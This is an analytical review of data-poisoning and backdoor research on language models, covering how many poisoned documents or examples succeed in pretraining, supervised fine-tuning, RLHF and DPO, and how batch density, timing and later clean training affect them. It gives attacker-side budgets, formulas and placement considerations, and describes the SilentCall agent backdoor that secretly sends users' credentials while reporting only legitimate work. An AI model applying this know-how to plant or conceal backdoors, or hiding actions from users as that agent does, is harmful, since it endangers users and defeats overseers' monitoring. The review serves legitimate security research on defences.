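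Tokens are also an imperfect unit because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, especially when the text is random characters. The gibberish in Souly's documents averaged about 650 tokens in the vocabulary the researchers drew it from, but the full documents averaged 1,680 tokens in training. The ordinary text at the start was too short to explain the difference, so the trained model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, probably broke the gibberish into smaller pieces.

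Not every token in a poisoned document teaches the attack. In the Pythia runs, each poisoned sequence was 2,048 tokens long, but only 300 were the German text the model was supposed to learn to produce, and the rest were ordinary English. The poisoning rate is therefore nearly seven times as high when it counts whole sequences as when it counts only the German text.

Anthropic assumes that one longer document can replace many shorter ones when it remarks that an attacker with one page guaranteed to be in the training data could simply make it bigger. This may be right, because developers cut long documents into sequences before training. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, a page of 420,000 tokens would yield about 205 sequences. If the trigger and the gibberish recurred throughout the page, the model might learn much the same from it as from a couple of hundred separate documents. But a filter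 could remove the whole page, and repetition within a page might teach the model less than repetition across varied texts. Testing this would require dividing a fixed number of tokens into more or fewer documents.

For now, reports of pretraining attacks are most useful when they give the number of poisoned documents, their average length and the size of the dataset, because readers can then calculate other measures, such as the poisoned share of the data. The number of documents is the best single measure of effort when an attacker has to get each page past a crawler and a filter separately, but it matters much less when the attacker controls a whole website.

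### More clean data can strengthen an attack

Even a complete count of the poisoned examples may not predict the result of an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters to answer in German whenever a particular user name appeared in the prompt. One model wrote the poisoned examples, for prompts with that name, and the original model wrote the clean examples, for prompts with other names or none. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples, still without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

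Adding clean examples made the backdoor appear. With the total fixed at 30,000, the rate of German answers rose to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were. The share therefore mattered a great deal in this experiment, but contrary to the old assumption, diluting the poison made it more effective over much of the range. This may be because the model needed clean examples to learn that the name distinguished the poisoned ones.

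This is an exception to the claim that only the count matters, but it probably has little bearing on pretraining. Even if 0.1% of pretraining tokens are poisoned, there are 999 clean tokens for every poisoned one, so the model has plenty of examples of text without the trigger. The exception matters mainly in small experiments, where a researcher who tests poisoned examples without any clean data could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

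### Damage that follows the share

For one kind of harm, the poisoning rate is the natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with either gibberish or French translations as the poison, and compared each one with a clean model of the same size at the same point in training. Their measure is

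Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

with both perplexities taken on clean text. A Δ of 0.02 means that poisoning raised the perplexity by 2%.

Over the range tested, the damage Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the rate multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ, so the damage doubles if a is 1 and quadruples if a is 2. The fitted exponent was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

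This surprised Halder and colleagues, because they could prove that a standard smooth model gives an exponent of 2. The idea is easiest to see with a single parameter θ. Suppose the loss on clean data, which measures how badly the model predicts, is ½h(θ − θ₀)². Its graph is a bowl with its lowest point at θ₀, and h says how steeply the sides curve. Poison at rate ε adds a small pull of strength εg, where g is the slope of the poisoned data's loss at θ₀. The model settles where the pull and the side of the bowl balance, which is at a distance of about εg/h from θ₀. Putting that distance into the clean loss gives an increase of

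½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

The damage depends on the square of the rate because the loss is flat at its minimum. A small step away from the minimum barely raises the loss, and a step twice as large raises it four times as much. With many parameters, h becomes a matrix H of curvatures and g becomes a vector. If G is the matrix of curvatures of the loss used for evaluation, the increase in that loss is (ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, plus smaller terms in ε³ and above. For small Δ, the relative rise in perplexity is almost equal to this increase.

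The proof assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that the losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near the minimum. A power series contains only whole powers of ε, so a fractional exponent means that one of these assumptions fails. Stopping training early cannot by itself explain a fractional exponent, because the remaining slope adds a term proportional to ε, which is also a whole power.

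Halder and colleagues suggest that a language model's loss is almost flat in a great many directions. Poison can push the parameters far in these directions, and longer training gives it more time to do so. In their theory, the error left by unfinished clean training shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. Where the two effects balance, the exponent is a = 2β/(β + γ), which need not be a whole number. They found signs of the required flatness in a 168-million-parameter model, but describe the link between the theory and real language models as a hypothesis. The evidence for the power law comes from fairly small models and from poisoning rates higher than those in backdoor research, so the law may not hold at very low rates.

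This is consistent with Souly's result because the two studies measure different things. Halder and colleagues measure performance on clean text. Nearly all the training data contributes to that performance, so it makes sense that the damage depends on how much of the data is bad. Souly and colleagues measure how the model behaves after a trigger that appears almost only in poisoned documents. Halder's poisoned examples also contained a trigger, so the models in that study may have learned a backdoor too, but the study's power law covers only performance on clean text.

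Together, these results are bad for defenders, because as a dataset grows, 250 poisoned documents do less damage to ordinary performance while the backdoor works as well as before. Suppose that a poisoning rate of 1% raised clean perplexity by 2%, and that the exponent were 1. The rate in Souly's largest model, 0.00016%, is about 6,000 times lower, so perplexity would rise by roughly 0.0003%, which is far too little to notice. With a higher exponent, the rise would be even smaller.

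A simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly may help explain the difference. Each training example in the model provides information about one of many separate features. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison. If each has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate the feature it affects, and a higher poisoning rate mostly increases the number of features affected. Halder and colleagues do not apply this to backdoors, but a rare trigger looks like the extreme case, a feature with almost no clean examples. Poisoned examples then provide nearly all the evidence about the trigger, whatever their share of the whole dataset.

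Planting a false belief about a famous fact might take more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, because the number of pages that state the fact correctly would grow too. For a product that hardly anyone writes about, a fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs at only one dataset size and one poisoning rate, so their results can't show whether the number needed grows with the dataset.

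## Poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Researchers studying supervised fine-tuning have mostly poisoned datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples would be 10% of the smallest of these datasets and 0.1% of the largest. One dishonest contractor could plausibly supply either share. Diluting the contractor's work with clean examples is affordable at this scale, but it would achieve very little if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did in the pretraining experiments.

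### A hundred instructions or fewer

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that about 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make T5, an older Google language model, treat a phrase of their choice as negative. But Souly and colleagues point out that this and other early work on post-training did not test how the attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

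Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each dataset contained harmless instructions, poisoned examples in which the model complied with a triggered harmful request, and as many examples in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. They scattered the poisoned examples at random and trained on each dataset once. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR at a given number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had an ASR of 96%.

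They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how the service trains a model. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

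Souly and colleagues also applied the formula search from their pretraining experiments to these results. For Llama it returned

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for the β that gives a target success rate s produces

β = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86).

The formula uses only the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly as the dataset grows. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about 3.4 poisoned examples, whatever the target ASR. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. The formula can't be right for the highest ASRs, because its predicted ASR never exceeds 86% and at least one of the models reached 96%.

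The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). It implies that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for an ASR of 80%, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. The gap may come from rounding the constant to 0.9. A value of 0.94, for example, would give 54 to 63. The formulas are therefore more reliable for showing how little the dataset's size matters than for estimating how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

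Souly and colleagues tested dilution by varying the number of harmless instructions over a wide range, but they always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. A developer's own safety data could easily contain thousands of refusals. A refused request looks much like a poisoned one except for the trigger, so adding refusals might counteract the attack more than adding harmless instructions does.

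The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. Attacks on Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an outside attacker will rarely know it.

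### One word takes fewer examples

*The 'Sure' Trap* used an even simpler behaviour. Its poisoned examples were harmful requests that ended in a one-word trigger and were answered only with "Sure". The datasets contained 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total. Most were harmless, and there were as many refusals as poisoned examples. With 20 to 50 poisoned examples, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% in Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

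After answering "Sure", the Llama models often produced harmful content, even though the training data contained none. This effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, with harmful content in 60% to 80% of triggered answers. The models must already have been able to write this content, so the poison only had to stop them from refusing. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" from about 50 examples, but it then stopped and produced almost nothing harmful.

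The attack needed roughly three times as many poisoned examples when the researchers removed all the harmful prompts from the fine-tuning data and attached the trigger to benign prompts instead. The trigger and the one-word answer stayed the same, but the models had to generalize to harmful requests, which they hadn't seen with the trigger. It took more than 150 poisoned examples before they reliably answered "Sure" to triggered harmful requests. Even then, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful content in only about 20% of cases.

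### A thousand examples for an agent's hidden command

The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed far more poisoned examples. It targets agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the date in the agent's instructions falls in a chosen year, the agent runs the command the user wanted and another that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, but its reply mentions only the legitimate work. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, each time on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if its ASR was at least 90%.

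Sixty-three of the 161 runs succeeded, all with at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. In one setting, however, it was still unreliable with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, so two of them missed the 90% criterion. All four ended with almost identical training losses, so a developer watching the training could not have told which ones had learned the backdoor.

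*SilentCall* presents these results as evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data. Part of its argument is that success did not rise steadily with the share: 22 of 48 runs succeeded at shares of 25% to 35%, but only 6 of 17 at 35% to 45%. This is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce that dip with so few runs, and success clearly rose over the whole range, from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to all 4 runs at shares above 65%. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisoned examples usually had a larger share of them too. The failures below 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half the data, are better evidence that a large share alone is not enough. Souly and colleagues provide a much stronger test of dilution because they varied the size of the dataset a hundredfold.

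Benign data mattered in another way, because it taught the agent when not to run the hidden command. Some successfully backdoored models also ran the command without the trigger. With only 795 benign examples, the median successful model ran it on 94% of untriggered prompts, which anyone monitoring its commands would quickly notice. *SilentCall* concludes that the poisoned examples must not outnumber the benign ones. Of the 36 successful models that met this condition, 31 ran the command on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of the other 27.

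The number of benign examples predicts whether a model stays within the 2% limit even better than how that number compares with the number of poisoned ones. Of the 35 successful models trained on at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 stayed within the limit, compared with only 4 of the 28 trained on fewer. The cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so this may be partly luck. It is still unclear whether the attacker needs a certain balance of benign and poisoned examples or simply a couple of thousand benign ones. This matters for the attacker in *SilentCall*, who publishes the model and supplies all the training data. A contractor who poisons a developer's large dataset would usually meet either condition without trying, because the developer provides the benign examples.

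### Ranking an answer and writing it

Preference training gives the attacker less direct control than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker writes the exact text the model should learn to produce, whereas a preference label only marks which of two answers is better.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) who writes harmful prompts that end in a trigger and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. To simulate this, they altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs and trained LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

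Tested on its own, the reward model trained without poison gave the harmless answer the higher score in roughly three quarters of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs, or 212 of them, reduced this to between 40% and 44% when the trigger was present, so the reward model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Without the trigger, it still performed normally, even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison worked about as well as choosing at random.

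To get the backdoor into the chatbot itself, Rando and Tramèr had to poison around 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100, ten times the number that misled the reward model. They explain that in the reinforcement learning stage the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer supply a harmful answer for the chatbot to copy. The chatbot has to write one itself after the trigger and receive a high score for it. More poison makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and puts the trigger into more of the prompts the chatbot is trained on.

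That second effect depends on the assumption that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear during that stage, and the attack would probably need more poison or fail. But Rando and Tramèr found that less poison was enough when they trained for longer or limited the attack to a single harmful topic.

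Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the dataset fixed, so their results do not show whether RLHF attacks need a certain number of poisoned pairs or a certain share of them. If every annotator labelled the same number of pairs, an attacker would have to control one annotator in a team of 20 to poison 5% of the pairs, or one in a team of 200 to poison 0.5%. They mention the simple precaution of having one person write each prompt and another rank the answers.

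DPO has no separate reward model, but it doesn't reliably make the attack easier. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In 3% of the preference pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and rewrote the preferred answer to mention a particular brand or political subject. Rando and Tramèr used a part of the same dataset that has about 42,500 pairs, so 3% of the whole is at least about 1,300 pairs. Fu and colleagues measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject after the trigger than a clean model did. Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82, and it was above 50 points for only five of the 22 models.

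Fu and colleagues describe a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the effect, and conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. That may be true of the more vulnerable models, but it should not be extended to all 22, because six had average increases below 10 points with well over a thousand poisoned pairs.

One reason DPO may fall short is that a model can learn to rank the attacker's answer highly without learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that the model would volunteer a negative opinion of AI whenever the topic came up. This increased the ASR in both models tested. The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, by comparing the log probabilities of the two answers. The difference

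log p(chosen answer) − log p(rejected answer)

is positive when the model considers the attacker's answer the more likely of the two. They conclude that this learned preference carried over only partially to what the models wrote in response to new prompts. That is possible because DPO compares just two answers at a time. A model may rank the attacker's answer well above the rejected one while some third kind of answer remains more likely than either.

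Rando and Tramèr's results fit the same pattern. They misled a reward model, which only had to rank answers, with 212 poisoned pairs, but needed about 2,100 to make the chatbot write harmful answers.

After supervised fine-tuning, *SilentCall* also tried reinforcement learning with a programmed reward. The reward encouraged the agent to run the malicious command exactly once when the trigger was present and never otherwise. This changed the ASR by at most 0.2 percentage points, but supervised fine-tuning had already raised it to at least 99.6%, leaving almost no room for improvement. The attacker also wrote the reward, which someone who could only poison the data couldn't do. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of how many poisoned examples an attack on reinforcement learning alone would take.

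### Why the budgets differ so much

The table lists the amounts of poison that worked at each stage. Some are thresholds that the researchers found by testing several amounts, and others are just amounts that were enough.

| Stage | Behaviour taught | Model | Success criterion | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Begin the answer with "Sure" | Llama, 1B and 8B | Nearly 100% of triggered answers | 20 to 50 |
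| Supervised fine-tuning | Give harmful content after "Sure" | Llama, 1B and 8B | Levels off at 60% to 80% | About 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answer in German | GPT-3.5-turbo | ASR above 80% | 50 to 90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Comply with harmful requests | Llama, 8B | ASR of 96% in one model | 100 were enough |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Treat a chosen phrase as negative | T5 | Phrase takes on a negative meaning | About 100 were enough |
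| Supervised fine-tuning | Secretly send credentials | Qwen3-4B | ASR of at least 90% | At least 750; common from about 1,000 |
| Reward model only | Score harmful answers above harmless ones | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | More than half of triggered pairs | 212 were enough |
| Full RLHF | Comply with harmful requests | LLaMA-2, up to 13B | Backdoor survives both training phases | About 2,100 |
| DPO | Mention a chosen subject | 22 open models | Average increase above 50 points | 3% of pairs, enough for 5 of 22 models |

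These numbers range from about 20 to about 2,100. This range is consistent with the conclusion of Souly and colleagues, *SilentCall* and *The 'Sure' Trap* that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Each kept the behaviour and the model fixed while changing the amount of clean data, and found that the required number barely changes as the dataset grows. That number can still be 50 for one combination of behaviour, model and training settings, and 1,000 for another.

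Some of the variation is unrelated to the behaviour. Changing the learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor by a factor of 4.5. In RLHF, affecting the chatbot took ten times as much of the same poison, in the same dataset, as affecting the reward model. The success criterion probably matters less, at least in supervised fine-tuning, because success can rise steeply over a narrow range of poisoned example counts. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples.

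These studies don't show how much of the gap between 50 and 1,000 examples comes from the behaviour and how much from the trigger. Complexity could plausibly explain most of the remaining difference, since running a hidden command looks harder to learn than saying "Sure" or switching to German. But *SilentCall* also used a subtler trigger. Its agent had to react to one particular year while benign examples contained other years, whereas Souly and colleagues and *The 'Sure' Trap* used distinctive words or phrases. *SilentCall* also used a different model, and it went through the training data twice, which should, if anything, have reduced the number of examples needed.

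*PoisonBench* offers a cleaner comparison, because Fu and colleagues used the same trigger and poisoning rate for all four subjects. In Llama-2-7B, the poison increased mentions of Trump by 96 percentage points and mentions of Starbucks by 95, but mentions of Tesla by only 4, although inserting "Tesla" into an answer is surely no more complex than inserting "Starbucks". In Qwen-1.5-4B, mentions of Tesla rose by 59 points and mentions of Trump by only 7. Random variation between training runs may account for some of this, since *SilentCall* found that changing the seed alone could move the ASR from 23% to nearly 100%. But if the pattern is real, the difficulty depends on how a behaviour fits with what the model has already learned, and an attacker can't rely on a number measured on a different model.

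## Where the poisoned examples fall in training

Two attacks with the same number of poisoned examples can produce different results if the examples reach the model at different points in training. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program computes a gradient for each sequence, averages the gradients and changes the weights once. Placement can mean density (the share of a poisoned batch that is poison), frequency (how often a poisoned batch comes up) or order (whether the poison comes early, late or throughout).

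An overall poisoning rate doesn't show how the poisoned examples are spread across training. The rate is 5% whether every batch is 5% poison or one batch in ten is half poison and the rest are clean.

### Packing more poison into a batch

Souly and colleagues tested their German backdoor by separately varying the density of poison within a batch and the frequency of poisoned batches. Starting halfway through Pythia's pretraining, they poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. At a given density, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples at all three frequencies. With denser batches, it succeeded in slightly fewer steps but needed more poisoned examples in total.

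The paper gives two lengths for these runs, 100 steps where it describes the method and 300 where it reports results. These lengths probably belong to two sets of runs, 100 steps for the density tests and 300 for the wider comparison of poisoning rates, because the poisoning rates differ. The 300-step runs had rates of 0.1% to 5%, while the nine combinations of density and frequency have overall rates of 2% to 50%, and only three of the nine have rates of 5% or less.

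Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report a batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each in *Pythia*. The table shows how many training steps an attacker could supply with 1,000 poisoned sequences.

| Share of the batch that is poison | Poisoned sequences per batch | Steps from 1,000 poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | about 2 |
| 25% | 256 | about 4 |
| 10% | 102 | about 10 |
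| One sequence | 1 | 1,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and that when each batch holds many poisoned examples, the examples run out before the model has taken enough steps. Clean batches between the poisoned ones did not weaken the attack, so "sequential" can't mean uninterrupted here.

The simplest account of training predicts that density should make no difference. Suppose that a share ρ of a batch is poison. In plain gradient descent the weights change by

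−η[(1 − ρ)g_c + ρg_p],

where η is the learning rate and g_c and g_p are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned sequences. The poison contributes −ηρg_p. Over k poisoned batches of B sequences, it contributes −ηkρg_p. The number of poisoned examples N is kρB, so this equals −ηNg_p/B, which depends on N but not on how the attacker divides N between batches.

That calculation assumes that g_p stays the same throughout, but it changes with every update. If 500 poisoned sequences are in one batch, their gradients are all computed on the same model weights, so much of their contribution is redundant. If they are spread over several batches, the later ones can correct errors that remain after the earlier updates. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, may add to the effect. It scales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a batch with five times as much poison won't necessarily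 move the weights five times as far.

The number of steps required also varies. When Souly and colleagues used batches made up entirely of poison, four steps were enough, but they contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences. More examples can evidently make up for fewer steps, but inefficiently.

An outside attacker will rarely face this trade-off. If 250 documents of one sequence each land at random in Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance that any two share a batch is only about one in five. The number of documents is then practically the same as the number of poisoned steps, so Souly's main experiments, which scattered the poison at random, can't show which of the two matters. The difference becomes important above a poisoning rate of roughly 0.1%, the rate Zhang and colleagues assumed, because the average batch then already contains one poisoned sequence and more poison mostly adds density.

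### Learning and forgetting rare facts

Research on how models learn facts offers a partial check. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each encounter, the model gave a higher probability to the correct words, then lost part of that gain before the next one, but the gains still accumulated. The first encounter added the most, and each later one added about the same amount.

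This supports the idea that a model learns rare material through many small updates. It doesn't test the gradient-step hypothesis directly, because Chang and colleagues did not compare ten copies of a passage in one batch with ten copies in ten batches.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted a 256-token sequence once into the training of Pythia models, using batches of different sizes. The larger the batch, the less of the sequence the model could repeat afterwards. With 128 sequences in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated at most about 12 tokens. A single example therefore has less effect in a larger batch, as the formula above predicts, because its weight is 1/B. But the result doesn't show whether each extra copy in the same batch adds less than the last, which the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis remains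 a plausible explanation of Souly's density results, though this experiment doesn't independently confirm it.

The forgetting between encounters could matter more to an attacker. Chang and colleagues define R as the share of the gain that remains some time after the last encounter, and found that it changes by roughly

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

as the time since that encounter grows from t₁ to t₂. For repeated passages and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25. By extending the fitted line, they estimated when nothing would remain and gave the answer as a logarithm, 11.02, without stating its base. The base must be ten, which makes it about 100 billion tokens. A natural logarithm would give about 61,000 tokens, far less than one of their batches of 4 million.

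Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. If a fact appears less often than that, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact. In Souly's 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the 250 poisoned documents were on average 48 million tokens apart. According to Chang's fitted line, the model would keep 84% of a gain over that gap. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap was about a billion tokens, and the model would keep half. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the gap would be 40 billion tokens, and the model would keep only a tenth.

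The logarithm helps explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little dilution. When they quadrupled the data for a model of fixed size, the gap quadrupled too, but on this line that lowers each gain by only 15 percentage points. The line also implies that 250 documents stop being enough at around 26 trillion tokens, when the gap passes the threshold.

That last figure is very uncertain, because Chang and colleagues measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest. For the same model at different stages of training, their estimates of the threshold range from about 70 billion tokens to over a trillion. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimates fall to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. A rare trigger may also fade more slowly than a fact about a government, because ordinary text contains little that would overwrite it. Still, the figure is a good reason not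 to assume that Souly's rule holds at every scale.

Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, found much faster forgetting. A model of 100 million parameters had largely forgotten a particular stretch of text after 1 to 5 billion tokens. But that result concerns memory of specific text, and each of Souly's poisoned documents contained different gibberish. All of those documents linked the trigger to gibberish in general, so each new one could reinforce that link even if the model had forgotten the exact wording of the last.

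### Early, late or throughout

After the early part of pretraining, an attacker seems to gain no advantage from choosing when the model sees the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's training after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps and gave each model ten fully poisoned batches, all at the low learning rate from the end of the original run. All three models had a high attack success rate (ASR) after four batches. They needed roughly as many batches when trained at the learning rate the original run had used at each point, although the results from step 35,000 were noisier.

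Chang and colleagues found that OLMo gained no more from each encounter with a text after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Biderman and colleagues report that a sequence's position in Pythia's training did not affect whether the model memorised it.

Huang and colleagues, however, found that later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer passages. But they compared steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and the first two come well before Souly's earliest checkpoint. Chang's 1-billion-parameter model was also unstable at its earliest checkpoint. A model may therefore learn rare material poorly near the start of pretraining and about equally well after that. None of these experiments tested a backdoor that early in training.

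Poisoning early may make a backdoor easier to conceal. The German backdoor at first also responded to some similar triggers. Further clean training quickly corrected these extra responses, while the backdoor itself faded slowly.

In fine-tuning, order has a much larger effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with the poisoned examples all at the start, all at the end, or at random positions. Random placement worked best. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed with 20. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean fine-tuning that followed largely removed the backdoor. How much of early poison's effect survives probably depends on the later training. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models kept about 46% of their original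 facts when the later training used varied examples, but only about 8% when it repeated the same statements.

Souly and colleagues describe the effect of small numbers of poisoned examples inconsistently. They write that 20 were sufficient at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, yet in a caption they call poison at the start mostly ineffective. Both descriptions could be right if 20 examples at the start left a weak backdoor and 20 at the end left none. They also found that poison at the end needed more examples when the clean fine-tuning before it was longer. They say they have no good explanation, but suspect that the clean examples move the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn.

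Some of the advantage of random placement may come from the poison's lower density rather than its position. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and moved the poison together with an equal number of refusals. Twenty poisoned examples at the end, with their 20 refusals, would therefore have filled little more than one batch and contributed to about two updates. Scattered through 10,000 examples, they would have contributed to nearly 20. Density can't explain why results differed between the start and the end, since the poison was equally concentrated in both.

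The learning rate when the model trains on the poison also matters. Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that decreased steadily during fine-tuning. Randomly placed poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end no longer did. If the rate falls to zero, the last 200 of 10,000 examples train the model at no more than 2% of the starting rate.

The experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo gives some further support to the gradient-step hypothesis. The batch size was one, so every poisoned example produced its own update. If only the total size of the weight updates mattered, dividing the learning rate by 16 should have multiplied the number of poisoned examples needed by 16, but the number rose only 4.5 times. The model seems to learn the behaviour more efficiently from many small updates than from a few large ones.

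A clean test of timing would keep the amount of poison the same and change only when it appears in training. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) compares a constant poisoning rate with one that rises during training, so that half the poison falls in the final 29% of the run. But the constant schedule contains 117,629 poisoned samples and the rising one 11,723, so any difference between their results could be due to the amount of poison rather than its timing.

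### How much of this an attacker can choose

An outsider who publishes text on the web has almost no control over where it falls in pretraining. Even if the text passes filtering, the developer decides the order. A dishonest contractor can get examples into fine-tuning, but the developer can still shuffle them.

An attacker who can't control where the poisoned examples fall in training loses little. Random placement was the most effective arrangement in fine-tuning, and in pretraining it spreads the poisoned examples thinly, which makes the best use of each one. Random placement is also fairly predictable. If 250 documents are scattered at random, about 25 will fall in the last tenth of training, and almost certainly more than ten.

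An attacker may be able to influence when the model sees the poison by choosing which source to poison. Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase that gives extra weight to data they consider high-quality. Poison in one of these sources could therefore arrive late, with little clean pretraining left to weaken it, and the model might see it several times. Zuo and colleagues report that the developers of OLMo 3 cap repetition at four to seven passes. If a repeat had as much effect as a new document, 50 poisoned pages seen five times each would have the same effect as 250 pages seen once.

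Some evidence suggests that repeated text can improve a model about as much as new or reworded text. Chang and colleagues found that repeated passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended up at a similar level. In Zuo's small model, repeating text after a long enough interval improved predictions as quickly as new text did.

The attack may be harder in this phase if the developer is lowering the learning rate towards zero. Souly et al.'s test from step 142,000 shows that a model can still learn a backdoor very late in pretraining at a low learning rate, but only with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, which no outsider could arrange. Their figure of 250 documents comes from poison scattered through whole training runs. The number needed in a final high-quality phase could be higher or lower, depending on how far the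 learning rate has fallen and how often the developer repeats the poisoned source.

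## Poison that must survive later training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data wants to affect the finished model, which users get only after several more stages of training. The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor may therefore differ from the number needed for it to still work in the finished model. Souly and colleagues' main result is that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor. They tested the backdoored models at the end of pretraining, and they state that they did not assess whether such backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

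### How a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues measured persistence in smaller experiments. They trained Pythia until it switched to German on almost every triggered prompt, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) started near 100% for every backdoor and fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how densely they had packed the poison into batches and how often a poisoned batch had come up. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

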